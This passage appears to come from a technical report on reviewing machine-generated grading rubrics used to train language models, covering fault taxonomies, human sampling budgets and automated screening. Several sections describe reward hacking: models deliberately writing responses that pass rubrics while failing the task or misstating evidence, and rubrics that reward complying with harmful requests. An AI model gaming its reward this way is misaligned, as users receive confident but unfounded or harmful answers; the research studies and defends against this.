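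### What developers report checking by hand

The manual checks described for generated sets are much smaller, and several test something other than the rubrics in the set. Viswanathan and colleagues' hand comparison used 50 prompts from the InFoBench benchmark, whereas the prompts in WildChecklists came from real chatbot conversations. The comparison supports the choice of method but doesn't give an error rate for the released checklists.

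Li and colleagues removed examples with abnormal lengths or formatting errors, but their human check on 940 criteria tested only the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort all 12,956 criteria in their analysis by type. Gunjal and colleagues say they generated rubrics to avoid costly human annotation. Their main evidence for the rubrics' quality is indirect. Judges agreed better with human preferences when using the rubrics, and the trained policies scored higher.

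*ResearchQA* comes closest to an audit of the rubrics themselves. Yifei and colleagues paid 31 annotators, almost all doctoral students, $25 an hour to rate criteria in their own fields. The annotators could mark a criterion as hard to judge, unclear, empty or wrong, and they estimated how much space a good answer should give it. They thought 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence. If that rate holds for all 160,000 criteria, about 21,000 deserve less than a sentence.

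The ratings may not generalize to every field, because the annotators covered only 8 of the 75. Fifteen annotators worked on natural language processing and six on computer vision, but only four had expertise in biomedicine. About 7,500 of the 21,400 questions come from health sciences and medicine, more than from any other area. The ratings are therefore good evidence about computer science rubrics but much weaker evidence about medical ones.

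Developers may well have read hundreds of rubrics while adjusting a generator and not thought it worth mentioning, so the lack of any mention in a paper doesn't show that nobody read them. An outside reviewer should ask how many rubrics people read from the final set, what those readers knew about the subject, and which faults they found. The developer should also be able to say whether it fixed only the faulty rubrics or changed the generator and regenerated the whole set.

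For some evaluation sets, people review every model-drafted rubric. For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts turned model drafts into rubrics that mostly had 15 to 40 items. At least one other expert reviewed each rubric and returned faulty criteria for revision, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. Training sets have many times more prompts, so reviewing their rubrics this carefully is much harder to pay for.

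### Reviewing less than everything

A developer can have people read every rubric in a high-stakes part of the set, which makes most sense where one bad criterion could hurt someone. That part has to be small because reading takes so long. At 26 criteria per prompt, the medical prompts used by Mahmoud and colleagues would have about 320,000 criteria, which would take 2,700 hours to read at the quick pace. A thousand such rubrics would take 220 hours.

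Someone also has to decide which prompts are high-stakes before reading the rubrics. A filter for dangerous topics might miss a question about a headache and blurred vision, although the answer could matter a great deal if the user is pregnant. The ordinary prompts outside the subset remain unread, and together they may influence how the policy writes more than the subset does. Readers should record the faults they find before correcting them, because a corrected subset can't be used to estimate how many faults remain in the rest.

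When there are too many rubrics to read, reading a random sample is the best way to learn about the whole set. Reviewing 400 rubrics with 26 criteria each takes about 87 hours at the quick pace and 600 at the clinicians' pace. Common faults will show up in the sample, but rare ones probably won't. If one rubric in 10,000 rewards a dangerous dose, a set of 130,000 contains about 13 of them, and a sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including any. A later section covers how large the sample should be.

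People who review finished rubrics can also overlook missing criteria. Sharma and colleagues had experts write everything themselves, partly because they worried that people who only verify model-written rubrics may become anchored to them. They don't measure this effect, but the worry is reasonable because a plausible list of criteria gives a reader little reason to look for others.

*DoGBench*'s procedure avoids some of this. Maintainers wrote rubrics without seeing the generated ones, and the generator had no access to theirs. The generated rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, while the maintainers' rubrics covered only 59.8% of the 361 generated criteria. Of the 137 generated criteria missing from the maintainers' rubrics, *DoGBench* classes 76 as routine or defensive checks that reviewers often leave implicit.

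When experts later read the generated rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of. This agreement alone doesn't show whether the model had found real omissions or its list had anchored the experts. The 9.1% of human criteria that the generator missed are easier to interpret, because the maintainers had committed to them before seeing the generated rubrics. At 30 to 60 minutes per rubric, doing this for 100 prompts would take 50 to 100 hours, which seems a good use of part of a reviewing budget.

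Reviewing the generator's instructions takes far less work, since one person can read them in an afternoon, but it is a poor substitute for reading the output. A reviewer who read only RubricHub's instructions wouldn't know that many of its rubrics exceed the length limit. Reading Gunjal and colleagues' instructions wouldn't have revealed the criterion about "immulcifiers" either, because the garbled word came from the prompt. The senior auditor who supplied the example rubrics for *FinancialAuditBench* closely controlled the pattern the model followed, but the accountants still had to check and revise its output.

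Another model can review the entire set. If reviewing a rubric costs about as much as generating one, reviewing 130,000 would cost around $2,600. Mahmoud and colleagues' classifier sorted 12,956 criteria by type, which would have taken a person about 108 hours at 30 seconds each. But the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the generator and approve criteria based on them.

People can test a reviewing model by planting criteria they know to be bad. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) does something similar by mixing generic statements and criteria from the wrong subject into the list, then measuring how clearly the scores separate these from the real criteria. Letting the model flag criteria is also safer than letting it rewrite them. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement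 between human graders and the judge fell from 0.76 to 0.56 in one comparison.

Criteria written during training are the hardest to review. Rezaei and colleagues' experiments added roughly 80,000, which would have taken about 670 hours to read at the quick pace. People who had read a subset or a sample before training would have seen none of them. Reviewing the generator's instructions in advance still helps, and a second model could check each new criterion before it affects the reward. If people did that check, the developer would have to hold back new criteria until someone had read them, and meanwhile either pause training or continue with the old rubric.

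## Reading one rubric for faults

Reviewers who read rubrics one at a time need a shared list of faults, or they will record the same problem under different names. A good starting point is RIFT, the taxonomy of rubric failures in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Its current version lists nine faults (the first listed eight). The researchers built it from 85 rubrics, some written by experts and some generated, including examples from WildChecklists and *OpenRubrics*. Three experts first wrote free-form criticisms, which a model grouped into candidate categories. The experts then labeled more rubrics and revised the list until they found no new kinds of fault.

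### The nine faults

Most of the examples below come from RIFT's own annotation guide.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A word of praise has no stated standard | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without an answer, source or procedure | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, with no totals given |
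| Non-atomic criterion | One item bundles several requirements that a response could meet separately | One 10-point item for a clear, accurate, concise and engaging summary |
| Missing criterion | No item covers something the prompt requires | The prompt asks for a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Misalignment | An item grades the wrong goal or rests on a wrong assumption | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
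| Rigidity | An item has the right goal but allows too few ways of reaching it | Code for reading a CSV file must use one particular library |
| Redundancy | Two or more items reward the same thing | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackability | A response can reach a top score by adding more of something countable | Ten pros and ten cons, with no check that they are relevant |
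| Miscalibrated weights | Minor items can make up for failing the main one | A decision memo earns 5 points for its filename and 1 for its recommendation |

Subjective language and ungrounded verification both make the judge guess. The rubric writer can fix "clear" by stating what counts as clear, but to check "totals are correct", the judge needs the actual totals. A strict criterion is not rigid if the prompt itself is strict, for instance when a user specifies the exact field names in a data file. Related criteria aren't necessarily redundant. A file can be valid JSON and still lack the required fields, so a rubric can reasonably check both. RIFT's test for redundancy is to remove one criterion and see whether anything changes apart from the points.

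The question about "immulcifiers" in Gunjal and colleagues' science set produced a misaligned criterion, because it assumes that the garbled word names something real.

Reading the criteria one by one won't reveal a missing criterion, a hackable rubric or bad weights. To find missing criteria, a reviewer should list the prompt's requirements before looking at the rubric, then check that the rubric covers each one. To test for hackability, the reviewer can try to write a bad response that would still get full marks. To check the weights, the reviewer can calculate, for each essential requirement, the score of a response that fails only that one.

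### Backward weights in expert rubrics

Rubrics written by experts can have these faults too. RIFT examined the weights in 60 expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench, which test AI agents on professional work and command-line tasks respectively. For each task, GPT-5.5 played a panel of five specialists. For a task on emergency heart care, the panel included an ambulance service's medical director and a cardiologist. Each simulated specialist voted on whether each criterion was essential, and RIFT checked whether criteria with more votes had larger weights.

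In 12 rubrics, every criterion received the same number of votes, so there was no order to compare. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation between votes and weights was negative, so less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. The average correlation over the 48 was only 0.195.

GPT-5.5 simulated the experts on the panel, so this is a disagreement between human experts and GPT-5.5, and the humans may be right in some of the ten cases. A slightly negative correlation could also be chance, since there are only six possible vote totals. But even if half of the ten are false alarms, about one expert rubric in ten has its weights backward.

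In the pregnancy example, a response kept most of its score after failing an essential criterion. The same researchers measured this effect in the expert rubrics, using the lowest-weighted criterion that most of the panel considered essential. A response that failed only that criterion kept 95% of the score on average.

### A worked example

In an invented prompt, a user writes: "My landlord is keeping my $900 deposit because of a carpet stain. The stain was there when I moved in, and I have dated photos of it. Write a letter asking for the money back, under 150 words." A generator produces this rubric:

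| Criterion | Weight | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The letter is firm, polite and persuasive | 3 | Subjective language; non-atomic |
| The letter is courteous | 3 | Redundant with "polite" |
| It cites at least three laws | 5 | Hackable: any three laws will do |
| Every legal statement is accurate under California law | 2 | Misaligned: the user named no state. Ungrounded: the judge has no legal text to check against |
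| It opens with "I am writing to formally demand" | 2 | Rigid |
| It asks the landlord to return the deposit | 1 | Miscalibrated: the purpose of the letter is worth 1 point of 16 |

The ninth fault is what the rubric leaves out. Nothing in it mentions the age of the stain, the photos or the word limit. A judge could reasonably give the following letter all 16 points:

> Dear Mr. Hale, I formally demand the return of my deposit. California Civil Code section 1950.5 governs security deposits, section 1941 requires landlords to keep homes fit to live in, and section 1954 limits when a landlord may enter. I have valued our good relationship, and I trust you will do what the law requires. Thank you for your time.

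The three laws exist and the descriptions are accurate, so a more careful judge wouldn't help. But two of the laws have nothing to do with deposits, the tenant may not live in California, and the letter never disputes the landlord's reason for keeping the money.

A useful letter would be shorter: "You kept my $900 deposit because of a carpet stain. The stain was there when I moved in, as the enclosed dated photos show. Please return the full amount within 14 days." The faulty rubric gives it 7 of 16 points, or 9 if the judge counts a letter with no legal statements as having no inaccurate ones. If both letters appeared in the same GRPO group, training would favor the useless one.

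A corrected rubric could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Legal letter | Short letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the landlord to return the deposit | 4 | met | met |
| States that the stain was there when the tenant moved in | 4 | missed | met |
| Mentions the dated photos | 3 | missed | met |
| Is under 150 words | 2 | met | met |
| Contains no insults | 1 | met | met |
| Doesn't assume which state the tenant lives in | 1 | missed | met |
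| **Reward** | **15** | **7/15 = 0.47** | **15/15 = 1.00** |

The corrected rubric no longer rewards persuasive writing, so a clumsy letter with the right facts gets full marks. A generator that avoids every subjective word will leave out qualities that users care about. Sometimes it is better to keep the word and add an example of what counts.

The weighted sum is also still lenient, since a letter that omits only the statement about the stain gets 11/15, or 0.73. *DoGBench* limits this problem by marking some criteria as critical and capping the score at 60 out of 100 if a response fails any of them. It also deducts a point if a response includes something prohibited, such as an invented command, but gives no credit for avoiding it. Under that rule, the legal letter wouldn't earn a point for containing no insults.

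### How much worse judges do with generated rubrics

Zhang and colleagues measured how a rubric's quality affects the verdicts based on it. Their benchmark, RubricBench, has 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, and in each pair people had already marked one response as better. They selected difficult pairs. In some, the worse response was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, better formatted, or more confident in tone. In others, the prompt had several unstated requirements, or the reasoning contained errors that weren't visible in the final answer.

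Each model picked the better of two responses, first without a rubric, then with a rubric it had written itself, and finally with one written by people. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
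| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between generated and human rubrics is about 27 points for most of the judges, and the smallest is 22, for Gemini 3 Pro. The people wrote their rubrics from the prompt, without seeing the responses, so they had no more information than the models. Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% as it sampled more rubrics, up to 32, but reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

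In a further test, two human evaluators judged 100 of the pairs. They picked the better response 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy on the same pairs fell from 83% to 54%. The study is small, but a drop of 31 points is far too large to be noise. It also means that a better judge won't solve the problem, since even careful people often choose the wrong response when they follow these rubrics.

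The worst results were on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics and on 91.3% with human ones. It did worse than guessing because its rubrics often listed the parts of a harmful request as requirements. In one published case, the user asks for fetishistic writing about a real celebrity. The generated checklist has items for sensory detail and dialogue, so the response that complies scores higher than the refusal.

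Ordinary prompts can produce the same reversal. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate, while the generated one checks the arithmetic. Under the generated rubric, a response that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails. RIFT would class this as misalignment, and it is hard to spot because checking the arithmetic seems sensible.

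Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose misleading pairs, so the 27-point gap is not an estimate of the damage in an ordinary training set. Most groups of responses will include some differences that even a mediocre rubric can detect.

### Recall and the "hallucination rate"

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics item by item. *Rubric recall* is the share of human criteria that match at least one generated criterion. The *hallucination rate* is the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion. Suppose people write five criteria, a model writes ten, and three of the model's match two of the human ones. Recall is then 2/5, or 40%, and the hallucination rate is 7/10, or 70%.

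Across five generation methods, recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8% and the hallucination rate from 54.1% to 76.2%. CheckEval, which starts from high-level criteria chosen by people, had the highest recall.

"Hallucination" is a misleading name for this measure. A generated criterion matches a human one only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so a slightly broader version counts as hallucinated, and so does a good criterion that the human writers left out. They left out a lot on purpose, and most of their rubrics have only four to six items. The matching is also imperfect, since people agreed with the model that did it on 79% of a 200-item sample.

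Another of their measurements better shows how many criteria are irrelevant. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was for its prompt, from 1 (invented or irrelevant) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones. That difference is worth correcting, but far fewer than three quarters of the generated criteria appear to be made up. The low recall is more worrying, because a reviewer can see an irrelevant criterion and delete it, but nothing in the rubric shows that one is missing.

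### When the evidence doesn't support an answer

The savings question is one of many prompts that nobody can answer from the information given, and the honest response is to say so. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 such tasks in *ImpossibleRubrics*. Each pairs a question worded to elicit a firm conclusion with a small set of documents that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

In one task, the user demands a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet still gave 20 of its 100 points for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials had taken place. A response giving 0.0% scored 100, and one explaining that the documents support no figure scored 36.

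To find out how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics from the questions and documents. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote a response meant to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that response alongside a prepared honest answer. Opus 5 then checked its own response against a written statement of what the evidence allows. A rubric counted as exploited if this response broke those limits and still scored at least as high as the honest answer.

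On the 150 tasks that all eleven models received, the rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for rubrics by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially hard tasks it ranged from 36% to 98%, but the researchers chose those tasks because at least two of three earlier generators had failed on them. Rubrics built directly from the statements of what the evidence allows were never exploited on the 45 tasks, so better rubrics are possible.

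For three Claude models, the rate was 52% to 60% when the evidence was insufficient and zero when the documents contradicted the question's premise. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with prompts that ask for a number or a yes-or-no answer when the evidence is insufficient.

These percentages depend heavily on which model does the final check. For 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, Qin and colleagues kept the responses and scores fixed and changed the checking model. Opus 5 found that 33.3% of the rubrics had been exploited, while Gemini 3.8 Flash found 66.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol found 75.6%. Both stricter models flagged every response that Opus 5 flagged, plus many others.

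It isn't clear which model is most accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, but the researchers then found that all three departed from the written requirements. The 8% to 26% range comes from the most lenient of the three checkers and may well be too low.

The results also vary between attempts. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had both exploited and unexploited rubrics. Regenerating a bad rubric may therefore be enough to fix it, but one good rubric doesn't show that the generator can handle that kind of prompt. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploitation rate from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, although the drop for Opus 5 could be chance.

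In all of these tests, a model reads the rubric and tries to beat it. In a milder test on 18 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each without seeing the rubric. At least one answer was honest in 13 of the tasks, and the answer the rubric scored highest was honest in all 13. In the other five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have picked an honest one. Training probably falls somewhere between the two kinds of test, because the policy never sees the rubric but learns over many updates to write whatever scores well.

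### Where generated rubrics hold up

Machine-written rubrics did much better in other comparisons. In *DoGBench*, they covered 90.9% of the 242 criteria that software maintainers had written independently. Of the 22 remaining criteria, 17 were missing from the generated rubrics and 5 conflicted with them. The two kinds of rubric ranked 85.0% of pairs of candidate documents in the same order.

A GPT-5.6 Sol agent with internet access drafted the rubric. It could install the software and run examples to learn what a reader would need to know. A model from a different family then challenged the draft, and the agent had to withdraw any disputed criterion it couldn't support with evidence such as a source file or a test.

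The 90.9% figure may be somewhat too high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the maintainers' rubrics from their review comments before the maintainers edited and approved them, which could make the wording of the two sets more alike. Two of the paper's contributors also work for Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares generated rubrics with expert ones from three finance benchmarks. Three analysts each chose which of the two rubrics they would rather grade with for the same 45 questions, without knowing which was which. In 135 choices, they preferred the generated rubric 107 times and the expert one 21 times, with 7 ties. The paper also reports confirmed errors in the expert rubrics. In one benchmark, the expert rubrics list many facts that the questions don't ask for, which is a form of misalignment.

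The preference wasn't uniform. One analyst's choices split 6 to 6 on one benchmark, and the objections to generated rubrics included missing steps, overly wide tolerances and too many points for a minor part of the question. The analysts were also in-house, so they may share the ideas about good grading that went into the generator's instructions.

These rubrics were also made in stages. One model researches every expected value, another reopens the sources and repeats the calculations, and a later review can move points between criteria. For a question about the retailer QVC, the draft rubric gave the denominator of two debt ratios as many points as each ratio the user had asked for. The review cut the denominator from 25 points to 15 and removed a requirement for primary filings, which the user had not asked for.

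### Why the results differ

The difference in reference material probably matters most. RubricBench's generators worked from the prompt, while those in *DoGBench* and *FinAutoRubric* could look things up. Lee and colleagues tested this fairly directly by running simpler methods with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one benchmark, the rubrics from their full process matched 60.8% of the experts' criteria, including the expected value, compared with 32.5% for rubrics the model wrote in a single call.

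How researchers count matches has an equally large effect. Across the three finance benchmarks, rubrics from the simpler methods covered 13% to 46% of expert criteria when a match had to include the right value, and 47% to 95% when it only had to make the same demand. Most of their criteria evidently had the right topic but lacked the answer, a fault RIFT calls ungrounded verification. RubricBench's strict matching would therefore give identical rubrics a lower figure than a comparison that accepts partial matches.

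How much it helps a generator to look things up also depends on the subject. Software documentation and company accounts contain facts that a generator can check. Looking things up helps less with many of RubricBench's published failures, which involve knowing when to refuse a request or question its premise.

Newer models seem to write better rubrics. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the rate on hard tasks was 98% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36% for Opus 5, but the two models also differ in size. Zhang and colleagues tested older generators, so the gap they found might be smaller with current ones. None of these studies used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra to write rubrics, so the size of any improvement is a guess.

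For a large training set, the time needed to write and review rubrics may determine which results apply. *FinAutoRubric* allows up to an hour to write each rubric and up to 50 minutes to review it. At those limits, 130,000 rubrics would take about 240,000 hours of model time. Many of the training sets described earlier used only one or a few calls per prompt. For rubrics written that way without a reference answer, RubricBench is probably the better guide to what a reviewer will find, especially on prompts that call for a refusal or a clarifying question.

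## Screening every rubric by machine

A script can check the format of 130,000 rubrics in minutes, and a language model can read them all for a few thousand dollars. Both can help decide which rubrics human reviewers should see, but neither replaces those reviewers. The cheapest checks should come first, to avoid paying for expensive tests on visibly broken rubrics.

### Format and duplicates

The first checks can be done by a script, without a language model. It can confirm that every rubric parses, that no criterion is empty and that the weights fall within the allowed range. Counting the criteria would have shown that many of RubricHub's rubrics exceed the generator's own limit of 25. A script can also list every criterion that has a negative weight and contains the word "not", which would find the inconsistently worded pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' sets. Someone still has to sort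 that list, because some of the criteria on it will be correct, such as a penalty for a response that "does not mention the risks".

Deleting exact duplicates is safe and keeps one requirement from counting twice. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) pool criteria that a model writes in five roles and remove only exact matches. When they had a model merge overlapping criteria and resolve conflicts, the resulting rubrics were 5 to 15 points worse at picking the better response on the RewardBench-2 benchmark, with every model they tried. They suggest that merging discards useful distinctions, and that a requirement may be important if it appears under several roles.

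*Rubricon* reports similar trouble with using several model calls to find redundant criteria. When one call's flag was enough to delete a criterion, distinct criteria were lost, and when every call had to flag it, duplicates remained. I would therefore have the software flag near-duplicates for a person to merge, or leave them in.

### Asking a simulated panel

The next checks look at what the criteria say. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, the paper behind the RIFT list of faults, borrows several measurements from educational testing. They use the votes of the simulated panel, whose five specialists GPT-5.5 chooses from the prompt without seeing the rubric. If $n_i$ of the $N$ panel members call criterion $i$ essential, its *content validity ratio* is

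$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

On a panel of five, four "essential" votes give a ratio of (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. Five votes give 1, three give 0.2, and none give −1. A criterion with a positive ratio counts as core.

Here is the faulty rubric for the letter about the $900 deposit, with invented votes:

| Criterion | Weight | Essential votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, polite and persuasive | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
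| Courteous | 3 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Cites at least three laws | 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Accurate under California law | 2 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Opens with "I am writing to formally demand" | 2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Asks the landlord to return the deposit | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |

Three further signals compare the votes with the weights. The rank correlation between votes and weights is −0.22, so criteria with more votes tend to have slightly lower weights. The two core criteria hold 4 of the 16 points, or 25%. The last signal is the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. Here it is 15/16, or 94%, because one of the core criteria, asking for the money, is worth only one point.

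That last figure depends on the rubric's length, so a reviewer should compare it with what equal weights would give (83% for the six criteria above). In a rubric of 26 equally weighted criteria, failing any one of them leaves 96% of the score, even if the weights are sensible. The rank correlation is undefined when all the weights or all the ratios are the same, so it can't be used on a set with equal weights.

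The paper also sorts criteria by how central they are to the task, from core to irrelevant, and rates them against a list of the task's objectives. Average relevance can mislead reviewers. When the researchers merged pairs of criteria into compound ones, the rubric got worse but its relevance score rose, because a compound criterion relates to more of the task. Tuning a generator to raise this score would produce more compound criteria.

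Screening a rubric takes six calls if one call describes the panel and a separate call collects each member's votes. At two cents a call, screening 130,000 rubrics would cost about $16,000. That is more than it costs to generate them, but far less than the $1.1 million it would cost to have a clinician spend five minutes on each.

### Can the signals find a known fault?

To test the signals, the researchers deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, producing 720 damaged versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the rewriting, for example by replacing a real requirement with a keyword count. In 480 versions, one of eight RIFT faults affected half of the criteria; the other 240 had lighter or heavier damage. The researchers tested the ninth fault, bad weights, separately.

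GPT-5.5 then scored the rubrics on 17 signals, and a simple statistical classifier used the scores to identify the fault in each of the 480 half-damaged versions. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers also showed Claude Opus 4.8 the same versions and the 60 originals, and asked it to name the fault or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time and answered "none" for only 18% of the originals.

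Opus 4.8's false alarms are a serious problem for anyone planning to ask a model whether a rubric is good. At that rate, it would flag about 107,000 of 130,000 sound rubrics. Some of the alarms may have been justified, since nobody had certified the original expert rubrics as faultless, and the same paper found backward weights in ten of them. But Opus 4.8 also missed all 60 rubrics that required a factual check but included nothing for the judge to check against. It called far too many rubrics misaligned and was wrong about two thirds of them.

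The signals' 18-point advantage is less impressive because the classifier was trained on labeled examples and Opus 4.8 was not. The classifier also wasn't tested on recognizing sound rubrics, so the experiment didn't measure its false-alarm rate.

Most importantly, the classifier used the change in each signal from the clean original to the damaged version, but a real reviewer has no clean original. For missing criteria, the strongest clue was that the rubric had shrunk by an average of 7.3 criteria. A reviewer can't see that from the shortened rubric alone, where the remaining criteria look fine.

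Some of the signals should still work when there is no original rubric to compare against. The paper also compared damaged and clean rubrics without pairing them by task. A rubric with half its criteria made hackable had a lower average content validity ratio than a clean one about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for rigid rubrics and 82% for misaligned ones. Real faults will often affect only one or two criteria, which makes them harder to see in an average, so reviewers should also check each criterion's ratio.

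Three other models from Anthropic and Google produced similar drops in the ratio, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-5.5. However, no human panel voted. The nearest thing to a test on natural faults involves an earlier, eight-fault version of RIFT. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the best F1 score for that version's automated signals against expert labels was 0.86. F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct.

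### Attacking the rubric

The panel judges criteria by their wording. A more direct test is to write a bad response and see whether it scores high on the rubric.

The easier version uses stock types of bad response, so a developer can generate one of each for every prompt without looking at the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a model write responses that discuss a problem fluently but never give the final answer, responses on the wrong subject, and responses that confidently give a wrong answer. If any of these scores well, something is wrong with the rubric or the judge.

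An attack aimed at a particular rubric will find more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present a system called RubricArmor that repeats four steps:

1. An attacker reads the rubric, writes a response intended to pass every criterion while failing the task, and names the defect. The attack counts only if the judge finds every criterion met.
2. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is really in the response and does substantial harm.
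3. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
4. The judge scores the bad response again. It must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer must agree that the valid criteria have survived. Otherwise the old rubric stays in place.

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only for "Paris". A response that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted repair.

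Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. With rubrics from a single direct request, the better response scored higher 70.11% of the time. This rose to 77.09% with repaired rubrics, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method. The rubrics barely grew, going from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark.

The most useful result for a reviewer is that asking a model to criticize a rubric is evidently much less effective than making it write a bad response that passes. When parts of the loop were removed so that the attacker only described possible defects and never wrote a response, accuracy was 71.69%, hardly better than with no repair. On two of the nine sets, accuracy was lower than with the direct rubrics, perhaps because the model tried to fix problems that weren't real. When the attacker wrote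 a response that passed the rubric but didn't try to make it bad, accuracy was 72.80%.

The headline result comes from a small generator, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. With GLM-5.1, the loop added only 0.9 points on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively right and wrong answers. GLM-5.1's direct rubrics already scored 85.4% there. The loop added 5.4 points on harder chat prompts, so stronger generators still benefit, though less evenly. Some of the gain may come from working out the right answer and writing it into the rubric. That is a legitimate improvement, but a reference answer would provide it with less work.

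Yang and colleagues then used each method's rubrics to train three small policies on 2,000 real chatbot requests. They measured each policy in five ways, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 settings, though some of the margins are tiny. On one measure, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 42.43% with the repaired rubrics and 42.15% with the best alternative. The gains on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of the medical benchmark HealthBench, are more reassuring because the training prompts weren't medical. The 7-billion-parameter policy's average score there rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with RubricArmor, compared with 30.8 for the best alternative.

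### Repairs that add too much

*Rubricon* includes a similar step called negative probing. A model writes the weakest plausible response that satisfies the rubric. A reviewer who sees only the prompt and the response lists concrete defects. A third model call then writes new criteria for the defects the rubric doesn't cover. In another step, a model tries to write an ideal response by following the rubric, and a reviewer lists what is still missing. This can expose missing criteria, which the panel signals detect poorly.

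The paper measures success by how closely generated and expert rubrics agree when ranking the same eight responses. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the average before these steps was 0.362. Negative probing raised it to 0.388 and the search for omissions raised it to 0.395. After a round of pruning and a second pass through the whole process, it reached 0.428, which is still modest agreement.

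Added criteria can also make a rubric worse. In one case, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. Rubricon added a criterion against stating with certainty that this is anaphylaxis. The criterion penalized the response that scored higher on the physicians' criteria, which plainly called it anaphylaxis and told the user to call an ambulance. After the additions, agreement with the physicians' ranking fell from 0.613 to 0.420. Pruning then removed this criterion and several others, and agreement rose to 0.925.

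Rubricon prunes criteria by comparing responses from a strong model and a weak one. It removes a criterion if the weak model's pass rate exceeds the strong model's by more than 0.10. It also removes criteria that a model rates as easy to satisfy with an evasive answer. Comparing pass rates is a good screen for any rubric set because it depends on how responses score. It can mislead where the stronger model behaves worse, for instance if it answers confidently when the weaker one says it doesn't know.

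Fu and colleagues try to prevent gaps from the start by having one model write criteria as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. For a request to analyze every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, an ordinary rubric rewarded listing them all, while the five-role rubric rewarded admitting that this is impractical. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the five roles scored 55.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 45.1% for five repeats of an ordinary request, so the roles do more than add criteria. A reviewer can check existing rubrics by generating a five-role rubric for each prompt and looking for criteria that several roles include but the existing rubric lacks.

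### Shared blind spots

If a drug's danger in pregnancy is missing from the rubric generator's knowledge, using the same model to attack, repair or review the rubric probably won't reveal the gap. This objection applies to most of these designs, even though their descriptions mention several "agents" or "roles".

| Design | Who does the work | What is separate |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | One model writes, attacks, confirms, repairs and reviews | GPT-4.1-mini judges the criteria |
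| Rubricon | GPT-5.1 writes, probes and reviews | GPT-5 mini judges; Llama-3.1-8B supplies the weak responses |
| Five-role rubrics | One model plays all five roles | Another model judges in the training experiment, but not in the preference tests |
| RIFT's seeded faults | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the faults | GPT-5.5 scores them; three other models repeat part of the scoring |
| *DoGBench* | GPT-5.6 Sol drafts | A model from another family challenges the draft |

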